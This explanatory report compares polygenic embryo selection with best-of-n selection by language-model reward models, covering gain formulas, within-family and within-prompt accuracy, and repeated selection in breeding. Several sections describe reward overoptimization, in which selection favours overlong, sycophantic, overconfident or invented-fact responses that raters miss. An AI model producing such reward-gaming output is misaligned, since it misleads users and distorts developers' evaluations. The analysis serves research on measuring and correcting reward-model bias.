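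| Candidates (n) | Extra length according to the formula | Actual extra length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 tokens | 32 tokens |
| 100 | 18 tokens | 66 tokens |
| 1,000 | 23 tokens | 164 tokens |

With 1,000 candidates, the winning response is almost always complete, so adding more candidates only makes the winner longer. The formula fails because length can keep increasing after quality reaches its maximum.

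A side effect can also reverse direction as n grows, much as wrong answers with more variable scores can overtake right ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few sycophantic responses with extreme rewards can outweigh a lower average. For example, suppose 10% of drafts flatter the user, and their rewards average half a standard deviation lower than those of other drafts but vary 1.5 times as much. If both groups' rewards are normally distributed, the share of selected drafts that flatter the user falls to 8% at n = 2, then rises to 24% at n = 100 and about 50% at n = 1,000.

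### Errors that raters miss and loss of variety

Researchers could make these measurements because they could define and count the quality. Factual errors that raters overlook are harder to study, since the same raters supplied the training data. Selection removes errors that lower the reward, makes those that raise it more common, and has no effect on the rest. An invented statistic could raise the reward by making a response look well researched.

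Suppose 10% of drafts contain an invented detail, and these drafts beat the others 60% of the time. If rewards are normally distributed, about 17% of the responses chosen by best-of-16 would contain one. Raters would see responses they liked better and have no reason to suspect a problem. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written response that confirms a mistake to one that corrects it.

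When correct answers are known, researchers can see accuracy fall as the number of candidates grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, best-of-n with one reward model reached 79.3% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, then dropped to 71.5% at 512 candidates. A similar decline could go unnoticed on open-ended questions.

Selection also narrows the range of responses, and the density of the winner's percentile, given earlier, can be used to estimate how much. If common responses score no better or worse than rare ones, two separately selected winners are n²/(2n − 1) times as likely to be identical as two unselected responses. The factor is about 8 for best-of-16 and 50 for best-of-100. Exact repeats of long responses would still be rare, but selection also narrows the range of arguments, plots and points of view. If 20% of drafts take a minority position and score lower than other drafts in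 60% of pairwise comparisons, only about 11% of best-of-16 winners will take that position.

No single user can notice that responses have become less varied, because each user sees only one. Detecting the loss requires comparing the responses that many users received to the same question. Average reward does not reveal the loss either, since it rises as variety shrinks.

### Removing a known bias

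The simplest correction for length is to balance the training data so that longer responses are preferred no more often than shorter ones. When Singhal and colleagues did this, the correlation between reward and length for general questions fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. For conversations, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

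Another approach estimates how reward rises with length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. Fein and colleagues tested a published method of this kind. When they pooled responses to different prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt, and there the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The pooled figure includes differences between prompts, which can't affect that choice.

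Their own method records the reward model's internal activity on long and short responses, takes the average difference between the two, and removes that component before the model computes a reward. This reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. In a separate test on mathematics problems, best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same method worked less well for confidence and failed for agreement. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher stated confidence and the correctness of the answer. Removing the confidence component raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, which had already rewarded confidence appropriately. Correcting for agreement also removed useful information. On mathematics questions that one reward model got wrong by itself, its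 acceptance rate for users' correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28% after the correction.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated bias. The reward models' disagreement with human raters fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models had not favored these two qualities more than people did and the training overcorrected.

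More recent methods target several features at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from real votes on pairs of responses, where the response people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that relies on style will get these pairs wrong.

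### Whether other biases take its place

Even a perfect correction for one bias can strengthen another. Suppose the reward is the sum of quality, length and confident tone, which are independent and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. Removing length from the reward reduces its standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.12, so quality and confident tone both have more influence on the ranking.

| Change under best-of-16 | Before correction | After correction |
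|---|---|---|
| Quality | +1.18 SD | +1.58 SD |
| Length | +1.18 SD | 0 |
| Confident tone | +0.59 SD | +0.79 SD |

The shift in tone and the gain in quality both grow by a third, and the developer would probably accept that trade. The trade is worse if the correction also removes some of the reward model's information about quality, or if shorter responses tend to be more confident.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a harmful case in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained a small Llama model with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the largest penalty, responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice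 test stayed level, so a developer who checked only that test and response length would have concluded that the correction worked.

This experiment used training, so the effect under best-of-n could be much smaller. It is also hard to predict which bias will grow. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people who described a personal conflict in which they were at fault. Sycophantic responses, which took the person's side, were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment, although a length penalty might favor these shorter responses.

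They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show that a correction to a reward model hasn't replaced one bias with another, because selection or training produces a different set. They recommend running best-of-n with the corrected reward model on responses from at least two language models, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the selected responses. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it with another.

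### Faster checks and stronger selection than with embryos

Unlike an embryo-screening clinic, a developer can check for side effects right away. If the selected responses are too long or too flattering, the developer can change the reward model or reduce n before the next prompt.

The developer also needs the check more, because the best of thousands of responses scores 3 to 4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1 for the best of a couple's embryos. If an unselected trait has a correlation of 0.1 with the score, selection would shift it by about 0.1 standard deviations in the embryos and 0.3 to 0.4 in the responses, provided the correlation stays the same among the highest-scoring responses.

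## Scores used outside the population they were fitted to

The accuracy in the gain formula is measured among the candidates being compared. Published figures often describe a different group, such as adults from many families instead of one couple's embryos, or responses to many prompts instead of one. If a score is half as accurate among the candidates as in the published group, and true values vary as much in both, the gain is half what the published figure implies at every n.

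### Schooling gains among strangers and siblings

The 2021 estimate that the best of ten embryos would gain about half a year of schooling came from several such reductions. The starting figure was how much more schooling the highest-scoring of ten strangers would have than a random one. Each later step made the comparison more like a couple's choice.

| People compared | Expected gain | Share of the first figure |
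|---|---|---|
| Ten strangers, same environment as the people in the association study | 1.55 years | 100% |
| Ten strangers, somewhat different environment | 1.36 years | 88% |
| Ten siblings, European ancestry | 0.53 years | 34% |
| Ten siblings, admixed American ancestry | 0.40 years | 26% |
| Ten siblings, East Asian ancestry | 0.35 years | 23% |
| Ten siblings, African ancestry | 0.23 years | 15% |

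A clinic that quoted the first figure to a couple of African ancestry would overstate their gain almost sevenfold.

The second row allows for changes in the environment. Children born now will finish school one or two generations after the people in the association study, and a variant that helped in one kind of school may matter less in another. The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.87 between genetic effects in the two environments, which reduces the gain by about 13%.

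The step from strangers to siblings is much larger and reduces the gain to 39% of its previous value. Siblings' scores vary less than strangers', which accounts for a factor of 0.71, as explained earlier. The remaining factor of about 0.55 arises because a given difference in score predicts only about half as much difference in schooling between siblings as between strangers.

### Why a score predicts less between siblings

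Scores for years of schooling predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people, mainly because the effect of the home can be mistaken for a genetic effect. Parents who carry many variants associated with long schooling tend to have more schooling themselves, and they often raise their children in homes that encourage it. Their children inherit many of these variants and also grow up in the home. An association study of unrelated people can't separate the two influences, so the score's weights include some of the effect of the home. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't help predict which of them would stay in school longer.

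Ancestry can also distort a score. If people in one region share some variants that don't affect schooling and also have better schools, the variants will appear to increase schooling. Researchers correct for this statistically, but the correction may be incomplete. Comparing siblings avoids the problem because they have the same ancestors.

Assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves, reduces the gain in two ways. First, it makes siblings more alike relative to the population. If the parents' scores have a correlation of m and the variance of the score is constant across generations, differences between siblings account for (1 − m)/2 of that variance instead of one half. With m = 0.2, the factor of 0.71 falls to 0.63. Second, it inflates the weights. When highly educated people marry each other, their children inherit schooling variants from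 both sides, so carriers of one such variant tend to carry others. The weight estimated for each variant then includes some of the effect of the others. Siblings inherit each chromosome independently of the others, which breaks up most of these combinations.

Assortative mating has this effect only if partners resemble each other genetically. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that if people choose partners by a characteristic that isn't genetic, such as inherited social class, their children's genomes vary as much as before.

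### The dispute over cognitive scores

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy polygenic scores lose when they are used to compare siblings. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), by employees of the embryo-screening company Herasight, reports only a small loss for the cognitive score described earlier. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 0.41 standard deviations on a short reasoning test when the researchers ignored family membership, and 0.36, about 88% as much, when they compared siblings.

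The 88% is a share of the association, not of the gain. Siblings' scores also have only about 0.71 times the spread of strangers' scores, so a couple would get 0.71 × 0.88, or about 62%, of the gain expected from choosing among strangers.

*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports a larger loss. The study followed British twins from age 7 to 26 and compared fraternal twins, who are as genetically similar as other siblings but are the same age. The table gives the predicted difference in the trait, in standard deviations, when scores differ by one standard deviation.

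| Trait | Between strangers | Between twins | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability, childhood | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Cognitive ability, adulthood | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |
| School exams at 16 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 59% |
| Educational attainment, adulthood | 0.29 | 0.17 | 58% |
| Body mass index, adulthood | 0.39 | 0.29 | 76% |
| Height, adulthood | 0.61 | 0.53 | 87% |

The contrast between height and schooling fits the explanation above, because the home a child grows up in affects exam results more than it affects height. After adjustment for the family's income, education and occupation, the score's average association with cognitive and educational traits stayed at 0.13 between twins but fell from 0.24 to 0.17 between strangers. As noted in the paper, part of that drop is built into the adjustment, because it includes parents' education, which the score also predicts.

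Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 88% and 51%, which is about two and a half times its standard error. Herasight's undisclosed method for constructing its score is also unlikely to explain it, because the company's researchers reached similar conclusions with a score based largely on the same published association study that the researchers who studied twins used for cognitive ability.

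The people tested may matter more. The twins were representative of British families with children of their age. The siblings in the Herasight study were volunteers in UK Biobank, a health research project whose participants are better educated than average. These volunteers probably come from less varied homes, so family background would add less to the association between score and ability among strangers, and a larger share of that association would appear to remain among siblings. The Herasight researchers argue that volunteering instead biases their sibling figure downward. If people with lower scores than their siblings tend to volunteer only when other advantages have raised their ability, the pairs who take part will differ less in ability than their scores predict.

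American data are inconclusive. In 736 pairs of siblings aged 9 and 10, the Herasight researchers found that 96% of the association remained, with a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. But *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated*, which also studied American children of that age, attributes the associations of cognitive scores mostly to differences between families. The loss may also depend on where and when researchers measure it. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries* examined 8,115 fraternal twins and found that the figure differed between countries.

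The earlier estimate of a 7.3-point IQ gain for a couple with ten embryos assumes that the score keeps 88% of its association among siblings. If it keeps 51%, the gain is about 4.3 points.

The twin researchers object to calling differences between families a bias, because these differences help to predict which children in a population will struggle at school. They are right about that use, since a school compares children from different homes and a score that partly reflects the home can still identify those who need help. But the embryos a clinic compares would have the same home, so only the association between siblings is relevant to its choice.

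### Disease scores

For most diseases, polygenic scores seem to lose little predictive power when used to compare siblings. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* (2020) tested 26 scores on tens of thousands of siblings and found that most of the predictive power typically remained. Two larger studies followed in 2025. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* (Moore, Davidson and colleagues) found no decrease in predictive power within families for 16 of 17 disease scores. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues) tested 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families and found that eight of the nine scores performed comparably within and between families.

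Both teams have links to companies that sell embryo screening. Tobias Wolfram, the lead author of Herasight's cognitive study, co-wrote the first paper. Kian Sadeghi, who founded Nucleus Genomics, and Nathan Treff, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, co-wrote the second. The companies benefit when a score works between siblings, because a couple has no reason to buy one that doesn't. Still, the two teams got similar results with separately built scores, and those results fit the general pattern that the loss is greatest for behavior, cognition and social status.

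"No decrease" can also mean that a test was too small to detect one. The test is informative for common diseases such as type 2 diabetes, where thousands of siblings are affected and both teams' scores explain more than 20% of the variance in liability. For a rare disease, a score could lose a quarter of its accuracy between siblings without the difference being statistically significant.

### Other ancestries

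Most people in association studies have European ancestry, and the weights transfer imperfectly to everyone else. One reason is that the studies usually find a marker that people tend to inherit with the variant that affects the trait, rather than the variant itself. Suppose that among Europeans each copy of a marker comes with an average of 0.9 extra copies of the causal variant. If the figure is 0.5 in another population, where recombination has separated the two more often, the marker predicts only five-ninths of the effect its weight implies. A European study may also miss variants that are rare in Europeans but common elsewhere, or estimate their weights poorly.

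The 2021 estimates imply that selecting among embryos of African ancestry yields 43% of the gain from selecting among European ones. Losses were smaller in the Herasight study, where the score kept 89% of its association with cognitive ability among Hispanic Americans, 66% among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans. The last figure is based on only 136 children and has a margin of error of about 46 points either way.

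Some of the improvement may come from better methods. Moore and colleagues used more than 7 million variants and information about what each part of the genome does, which makes it easier to identify causal variants that populations share. But African Americans also have some European ancestry, which the Herasight researchers assume averages about 20%. In a Nigerian sample, disease scores built in a similar way explained only 28% as much variance as in Europeans. The expected gain is proportional to the square root of the variance explained, so Nigerian couples could expect about 53% of the European gain.

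Some studies report these losses as a drop in association and others as a drop in variance explained. A score that keeps 66% of its association explains only 44% as much variance. The gain from selection is proportional to the association, so at 66% the best of ten embryos would gain about 4.8 IQ points instead of 7.3. This estimate assumes that the loss between siblings is the same in every ancestry group, because the ancestry comparisons used children from different families.

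### Accuracy across prompts and within one

The gain from best-of-n with a language model depends on how accurate the score is among responses to the same prompt, just as the gain from embryo screening depends on accuracy within a family. A score can correlate highly with quality across a whole dataset just by separating easy questions, where most responses are good, from hard ones, where many are poor. This doesn't help choose among several answers to the same question. No source makes this comparison with embryo screening, but the same formula covers both.

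Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5 with reference labels for response quality. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between ratings and labels was 0.47 across the dataset but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

The pooled correlation is a mixture:

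pooled r = √(B₁ × B₂) × r_between + √(W₁ × W₂) × r_within

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the variance in ratings and in labels that lie between prompts, here 74% and 81%. W₁ and W₂ are the shares within prompts, 26% and 19%. With these values, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 to the total of 0.47.

Applying the gain formula to the pooled figures overstates both the accuracy and the standard deviation of quality. The accuracy is 0.27 within prompts, not 0.47, and because only 19% of the variance lies within prompts, the standard deviation there is √0.19, or 0.44, times the pooled value. Correcting both reduces the estimated gain to about a quarter of the naive estimate. In the schooling example, moving from strangers to siblings reduced it to 39%. Inheritance fixes the siblings' share of the variance at about one half, whereas the share within prompts depends on which prompts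 and responses the dataset contains.

Under the normal model, a score captures a share r of the improvement that a perfect score would give, so the judge should have captured 27%. It actually captured 21%, and picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Ties probably explain much of the shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 different numbers and rated both responses the same in two-thirds of all pairs, and ties can only be broken at random.

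Asking the judge to compare two responses directly worked better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately unhelpful, which makes both results look better than they would in normal use. Landesberg also found that direct comparison did not always keep its advantage when the judge chose among four responses.

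A model's confidence in its own answers raises the same problem. A confidence measure can be right on average about which questions the model will get wrong and still give every answer to a question the same score. Weighting a vote among those answers by confidence would then be no better than an ordinary vote. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) tested this kind of weighted vote with different ways of measuring confidence. The better a method separated right from wrong answers to the same question, the more it improved the vote.

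### A built-in advantage for reward models

Reward models have an advantage over polygenic scores here because they are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Scoring every response to an easy prompt higher therefore does not reduce their training loss. The genetic equivalent would be to estimate every weight from differences between siblings. Geneticists have run such studies, but with too few siblings so far to produce a strong score for cognitive ability.

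Rewards differ a good deal between prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined six reward models on a set of human ratings. Practically none of the variance in the ratings lay between prompts, compared with 34% to 64% of the variance in the rewards. These differences do not affect best-of-n, but they would distort any accuracy figure that pools the prompts.

Differences in average reward between prompts may be useful to a developer who picks training data for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If the developer keeps the best 30% of responses from a large collection, responses to different prompts compete with each other. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average reward, the rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

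Another experiment compared small reward models trained in three ways. The model that was most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs, compared with 75.3%) would be slightly better for best-of-n, but it selected a worse collection of training data than the model that had also learned each prompt's average rating.

A reward model's average accuracy within prompts can hide large differences between them. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) measured how often a reward model scored a right response above a wrong one in groups that contained both. The average was 79% and the median 92%, so the model did very well on at least half the groups and badly on some.

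### Benchmarks as predictors of best-of-n results

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with known right choices. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed to predict practical results. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones.

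The researchers scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and then used each to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tests. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.87. Similarly, *RM-Bench* (2024) had earlier found that reward models with higher scores on its own benchmark gave larger best-of-n improvements in programming and mathematics.

The correlation across 113 reward models may come mostly from separating very bad models from decent ones. Malik and colleagues list both results for 17 of the models, including three that they deliberately trained on reversed preferences and that scored 42 or less on the benchmark. The correlation is 0.92 across all 17 but about 0.51 among the 13 that scored above 55. Developers choose among models like those 13, so the benchmark is only moderately useful for that choice, though it is very useful for ruling out bad models.

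Benchmarks predict the results of training less well than the results of best-of-n. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after training on human feedback. Malik and colleagues found part of the explanation by using 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Reward models built from the same family of models raised its average to about 60, but the one that did best in best-of-16 came from a different family and raised it only to 54.5. Training changes what the language model writes, while best-of-n only picks from what it already writes, so errors that hardly matter in best-of-n can matter in training.

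### New kinds of prompt

A reward model's training prompts correspond to the people in an association study, and the model can be less accurate when users' requests differ from those prompts. Malik and colleagues compared two reward models that had the same base model but were trained on different collections of human and automatic comparisons, Skywork and Tulu.

| Training data | Benchmark score | Average result with best-of-16 |
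|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 |

The model with the lower benchmark score selected better responses. The Tulu collection includes responses from the same language model that wrote the 16 candidates, so the advantage could come from familiar prompts, familiar responses or both.

The best training data also depended on the task. Among reward models trained from this base, the best one trained on the Tulu collection chose the factually accurate response 74% of the time, and the best one trained on the Skywork collection did so 63% of the time. The Tulu model chose the answer that stayed on topic 71% of the time, and the Skywork model 94%. Training on both collections gave a higher average score than training on either alone, much as including more ancestries in an association study should improve a polygenic score.

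In rejection sampling, a cutoff chosen on one set of prompts may also be wrong for another. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff that kept 30% of responses in half of a dataset. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% of responses in the other half and, for five of the six models, 46% to 60% in a related dataset from a later year.

### Responses from a newer model

Developers often keep a reward model while replacing the language model that writes the responses. If the new language model is better, the gain from selection can fall even when the reward model's errors stay the same size, because the candidates differ less in quality.

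Let σ be the standard deviation of true value among the candidates and s the standard deviation of an independent error in the reward. The accuracy is then σ/√(σ² + s²), so:

gain = i(n) × σ² / √(σ² + s²)

In the earlier example with an accuracy of 0.5, σ was 1 and s² was 3. If a newer model's responses vary half as much, the accuracy falls to 0.28 and the gain to 28% of its former size, because the lower spread reduces the gain both directly and through the accuracy. Malik and colleagues met this problem with stronger language models, which answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model made little difference, so they used a weaker one. Their correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a language model that gave many bad responses.

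A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to detect. Malik and colleagues' test of factual accuracy includes wrong responses from models told to make subtle errors and from models that made mistakes unprompted. Reward models had the most trouble with the unprompted mistakes, so a benchmark made only from deliberate errors would overstate how well they catch real ones.

Reward models also slightly favor responses from the family of models they were built on. Malik and colleagues found this by comparing how different reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. If all the candidates come from one language model, they all get this bonus and it does not affect the choice, just as the part of a score that sibling embryos share does not affect the choice among them. The bonus matters when a developer draws candidates from several models.

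### The shift that selection itself causes

Even with familiar prompts and an unchanged language model, best-of-n shifts selection toward responses that were rare in the training data, so a low average error on ordinary responses does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose a reward model's average error is ε on responses like those it was trained on. A new language model may write some responses up to k times as often as they appeared in the training data, and best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by up to n. The average error among the selected responses can therefore be as high as k × n × ε. With ε = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, k = 5 and n = 100, this limit is 0.5.

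The selected responses come close to the limit only if the errors fall on the responses with the highest rewards, as in the earlier example, where 1 response in 1,000 was unsound but outscored every sound one. Suppose these unsound responses are worthless, all other rewards are exact, and a new language model writes the worthless responses five times as often.

| Responses | Share that are worthless but get the top reward |
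|---|---|
| Training data | 0.1% |
| New language model, one draw | 0.5% |
| Old language model, best of 100 | 10% |
| New language model, best of 100 | 39% |

A change of language model that looks harmless in single responses quadruples the failures after best-of-n selection. If the same average error were spread evenly over all responses, it would still be 0.001 after selection. Because the average error is the same in both cases, a developer who replaces the language model needs to recheck the reward model on responses that the new model writes and best-of-n selects.

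Embryo selection causes a much smaller shift because a couple has so few candidates. The twin researchers also tested whether the relationship between score and trait stops being linear at high or low scores. They found no sign of this for cognitive ability or education, between strangers or between twins. For body mass index, a curve fitted slightly better than a straight line but explained hardly any more of the variation. A couple's estimate is therefore much more likely to be wrong because it is based on data from strangers, or from people of another ancestry, than because their best embryo has an unusually high score.

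## Repeating the selection over several rounds

A single selection gains little from a larger batch, since the best of 1,000 candidates is only about twice as far above average as the best of 10. Breeders get around this limit by breeding from the best animals and then selecting again among the offspring. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model on its own best responses and then select among its new responses.

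### How the rounds add up

Best-of-4 selection has an intensity of 1.03. If five rounds each raise the average by 1.03 standard deviations, the total gain is 5.15, compared with 3.25 for a single best-of-1,024 selection. Repeated selection gains more because each round starts from a higher average and needs only a moderately lucky candidate, while the winner of a single batch has to be extraordinary by the original population's standards. After five rounds, the average offspring would score as high as the top 1 in 8 million of the original population.

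Each round gains as much as the last only if the new generation varies as much and the score stays equally accurate. Suppose accuracy (r) falls by 20% and the standard deviation of true value (σ) by 10% after every round. Each round then gains 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, times as much as the one before. The table gives the gains in units of the first round's r × σ.

| Round of best-of-4 | Total gain, nothing lost | Gain in this round, with losses | Total gain, with losses |
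|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.53 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 0.38 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 5.15 | 0.28 | 2.97 |

With these losses, five rounds gain slightly less than a single best-of-1,024 selection at the original accuracy, and no number of rounds could gain more than 3.7. Five rounds would gain 4.2 if only the spread fell and 3.5 if only the accuracy fell.

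### The breeder's equation

Breeders care about progress per year, so they divide the gain by the time one round takes. *In pursuit of a better world* gives the usual form of the breeder's equation:

gain per year = i × r × σ / L

L is the generation interval, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. σ is the standard deviation of the genetic values, since only genes pass to the next generation. An older version, which *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* credits to the animal breeder Jay Lush, is R = h² × S, where R is the gain per generation, h² is the heritability, and S is how far the selected parents' own measurements exceed the average. The gain is halved if breeders select only one parent, as happens when they can't control which pollen reaches a plant.

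The equation explains much of the appeal of DNA-based scores. A breeder can score a calf at birth instead of waiting years for records from its daughters. If this halves the generation interval, the breeder can make the same gain per year with half the accuracy. But faster cycles also bring the losses sooner. Jannink (2010), in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, simulated barley breeding with cycles half as long. Early gains were much larger, but the population lost many favorable variants and much of its genetic variance. The score also lost accuracy, and progress stopped at a low level.

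### The Bulmer effect

Selected parents all have high scores, so they differ less from each other than the population they came from, and their families differ less too. Geneticists call the resulting loss of variance the Bulmer effect. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, give a formula for the variance of the scores in the next generation:

new variance = ½ × (1 − k) × old variance + ½ × original variance

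Here k is the share of the variance among the parents that selection removes. The first term is the variation between families. The second is the variation among siblings, which inheritance renews in every generation. This is the same half of the variation that lets a couple choose among their embryos.

If breeders keep the top 5%, k is 0.86. After about three generations, the variance settles at 1/(1 + k), or 54% of its original value, and the gain per round settles at 27% below the first round's gain. In the paper's example, the accuracy of the score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Because the effect levels off, it is milder than the compounding losses in the table above. If every parent is the best of four animals drawn from the whole population, k is 0.51, and the Bulmer effect alone reduces the five-round total from 5.15 to about 4.4.

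The gain per round shrinks more with selection on a DNA score than with selection on an animal's own performance. Van Grevenhof and colleagues compared the two at the same initial accuracy of 0.5, again keeping the top 5%. The gain fell by 27% with the DNA score and by 14% with performance. A DNA score captures the same part of the genetic variation every round, so selection uses that part up, while performance reflects all of the variation, though imprecisely.

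Part of the loss is temporary. An animal with an unfavorable variant is usually selected only if it has favorable ones elsewhere. Good and bad variants therefore tend to occur together in selected animals and cancel out, which hides some of the variance. Recombination, the swapping of segments between paired chromosomes, separates them again. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* (Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments from the 1970s in which fruit flies responded less to long-term selection when researchers suppressed recombination.

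Real livestock populations can lose only a modest amount of genetic variance. Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020), in *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, found that genetic variance among females of a dairy sheep breed had fallen by about 13%, over a period that Misztal and colleagues put at 30 years. The Bulmer effect accounted for 10 percentage points of the loss and growing relatedness for the other 3.

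### Variants that disappear for good

Recombination can't bring back a variant that no parent carries. In *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022) simulated 50 generations of livestock, each with 1,000 offspring, and used the best fifth as parents. When they selected on a DNA-based score for a trait without gene interactions, the genetic variance fell by more than 20% in the first three generations. After 50 generations, less than 20% of the original variance remained, and about 40% of the positions that affected the trait no longer varied.

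The losses changed which method did best. In the first generation, a DNA score without the animal's own record had an accuracy of about 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the animal's own performance. But after 50 generations, selection on performance had produced a larger total gain because it had kept about 40% of the genetic variance.

A 20% fall in variance is an 11% fall in standard deviation. The standard deviation in this simulation therefore fell about as much over three generations as it does in one round of the opening example, so a 10% fall per round is pessimistic for a population of this size.

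Rare variants are most at risk because a few unlucky births can eliminate them and association studies estimate their effects poorly. In *Genomic selection strategies and their potential to maintain rare alleles*, Schrauf, Vandenplas and colleagues (2026) tested a score that gives extra weight to rare variants with apparently favorable effects. At the starting setting, a variant carried on 1% of chromosomes counts about 23 times as much as an equally strong one at 50%. Selecting on this score produced slower gains at first, but the total gain overtook that of ordinary selection after 20 to 24 generations. A second method, which limited how far the frequencies of such variants could fall, did no better than ordinary selection.

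### Scores that go out of date

A polygenic score also loses accuracy because its weights describe the population in which researchers estimated them. Recombination gradually separates the markers from the variants that affect the trait, and selection removes the variation that the score captures before the variation it misses. The rate of decay differs greatly between studies:

| Population | Accuracy without refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
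|---|---|---|
| Laying hens, average of 16 traits | 0.43, then 0.33 one generation later | 0.49 |
| Simulated crop | about 0.75, then 0.2 after two generations and almost 0 after four | about 0.75 |
| Pigs, growth | down 19% by the ninth generation | |
| Pigs, fitness traits | down 41% by the ninth generation | |

The figures for hens come from *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* (Wolc, Arango and colleagues, 2011). The score was based on a few hundred birds and relied partly on how closely the birds were related, which explains the sharp drop in accuracy in the first generation. Accuracy then declined more slowly, and after five generations it was still 0.43 to 0.52 for the four traits that seemed to depend on the fewest genes and about 0.23 for the four that seemed to depend on the most.

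In *Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models*, Hamazaki, Tsuda and Iwata (2026) simulated the crop with only 250 plants per generation. Without refitting, genetic gain stopped after the second generation. When they refitted the score after that generation with data from the new plants, gain continued through the fourth. The pig figures, which *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* cites from commercial herds, amount to a loss of only about 3% to 6% per generation. The 20% loss per round in the opening example is therefore realistic for a score built from a small sample but high for one built from a large sample.

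Selection itself seems to cause part of the decline in accuracy. In *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, accuracy dropped sharply for the traits that breeders selected for but hardly changed for flowering time and final plant height, even though all the traits were measured on the same plants. The estimates are noisy, but a gradual loss of relatedness would have affected all the traits alike.

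Regular refitting can prevent most of the decline. In the fish-breeding simulation in *Testing strategies for genomic selection in aquaculture breeding programs*, refitting the weights every generation kept accuracy almost level. In the opening example, holding accuracy constant by refitting would raise the five-round total from 3.0 to 4.2.

### Iterated embryo selection

Couples can't repeat the selection in this way, because the next round of breeding would have to wait until their child grew up. Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to remove the wait. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a laboratory would turn cells from several donors into stem cells and then into eggs and sperm, combine these into embryos, and score them. It would turn the best embryos back into stem cells and start again. After perhaps a dozen rounds, it would transfer the final embryos to the womb.

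Branwen calls the method distant and dependent on many laboratory breakthroughs. Researchers have made progress in growing eggs from stem cells, mainly in mice and rats, but the method requires every step to work reliably in human cells, many times in a row. Branwen roughly estimates the cost at $1 million to $100 million. At that price, a laboratory could not start over for each couple, so the children might not be related to the people who raised them.

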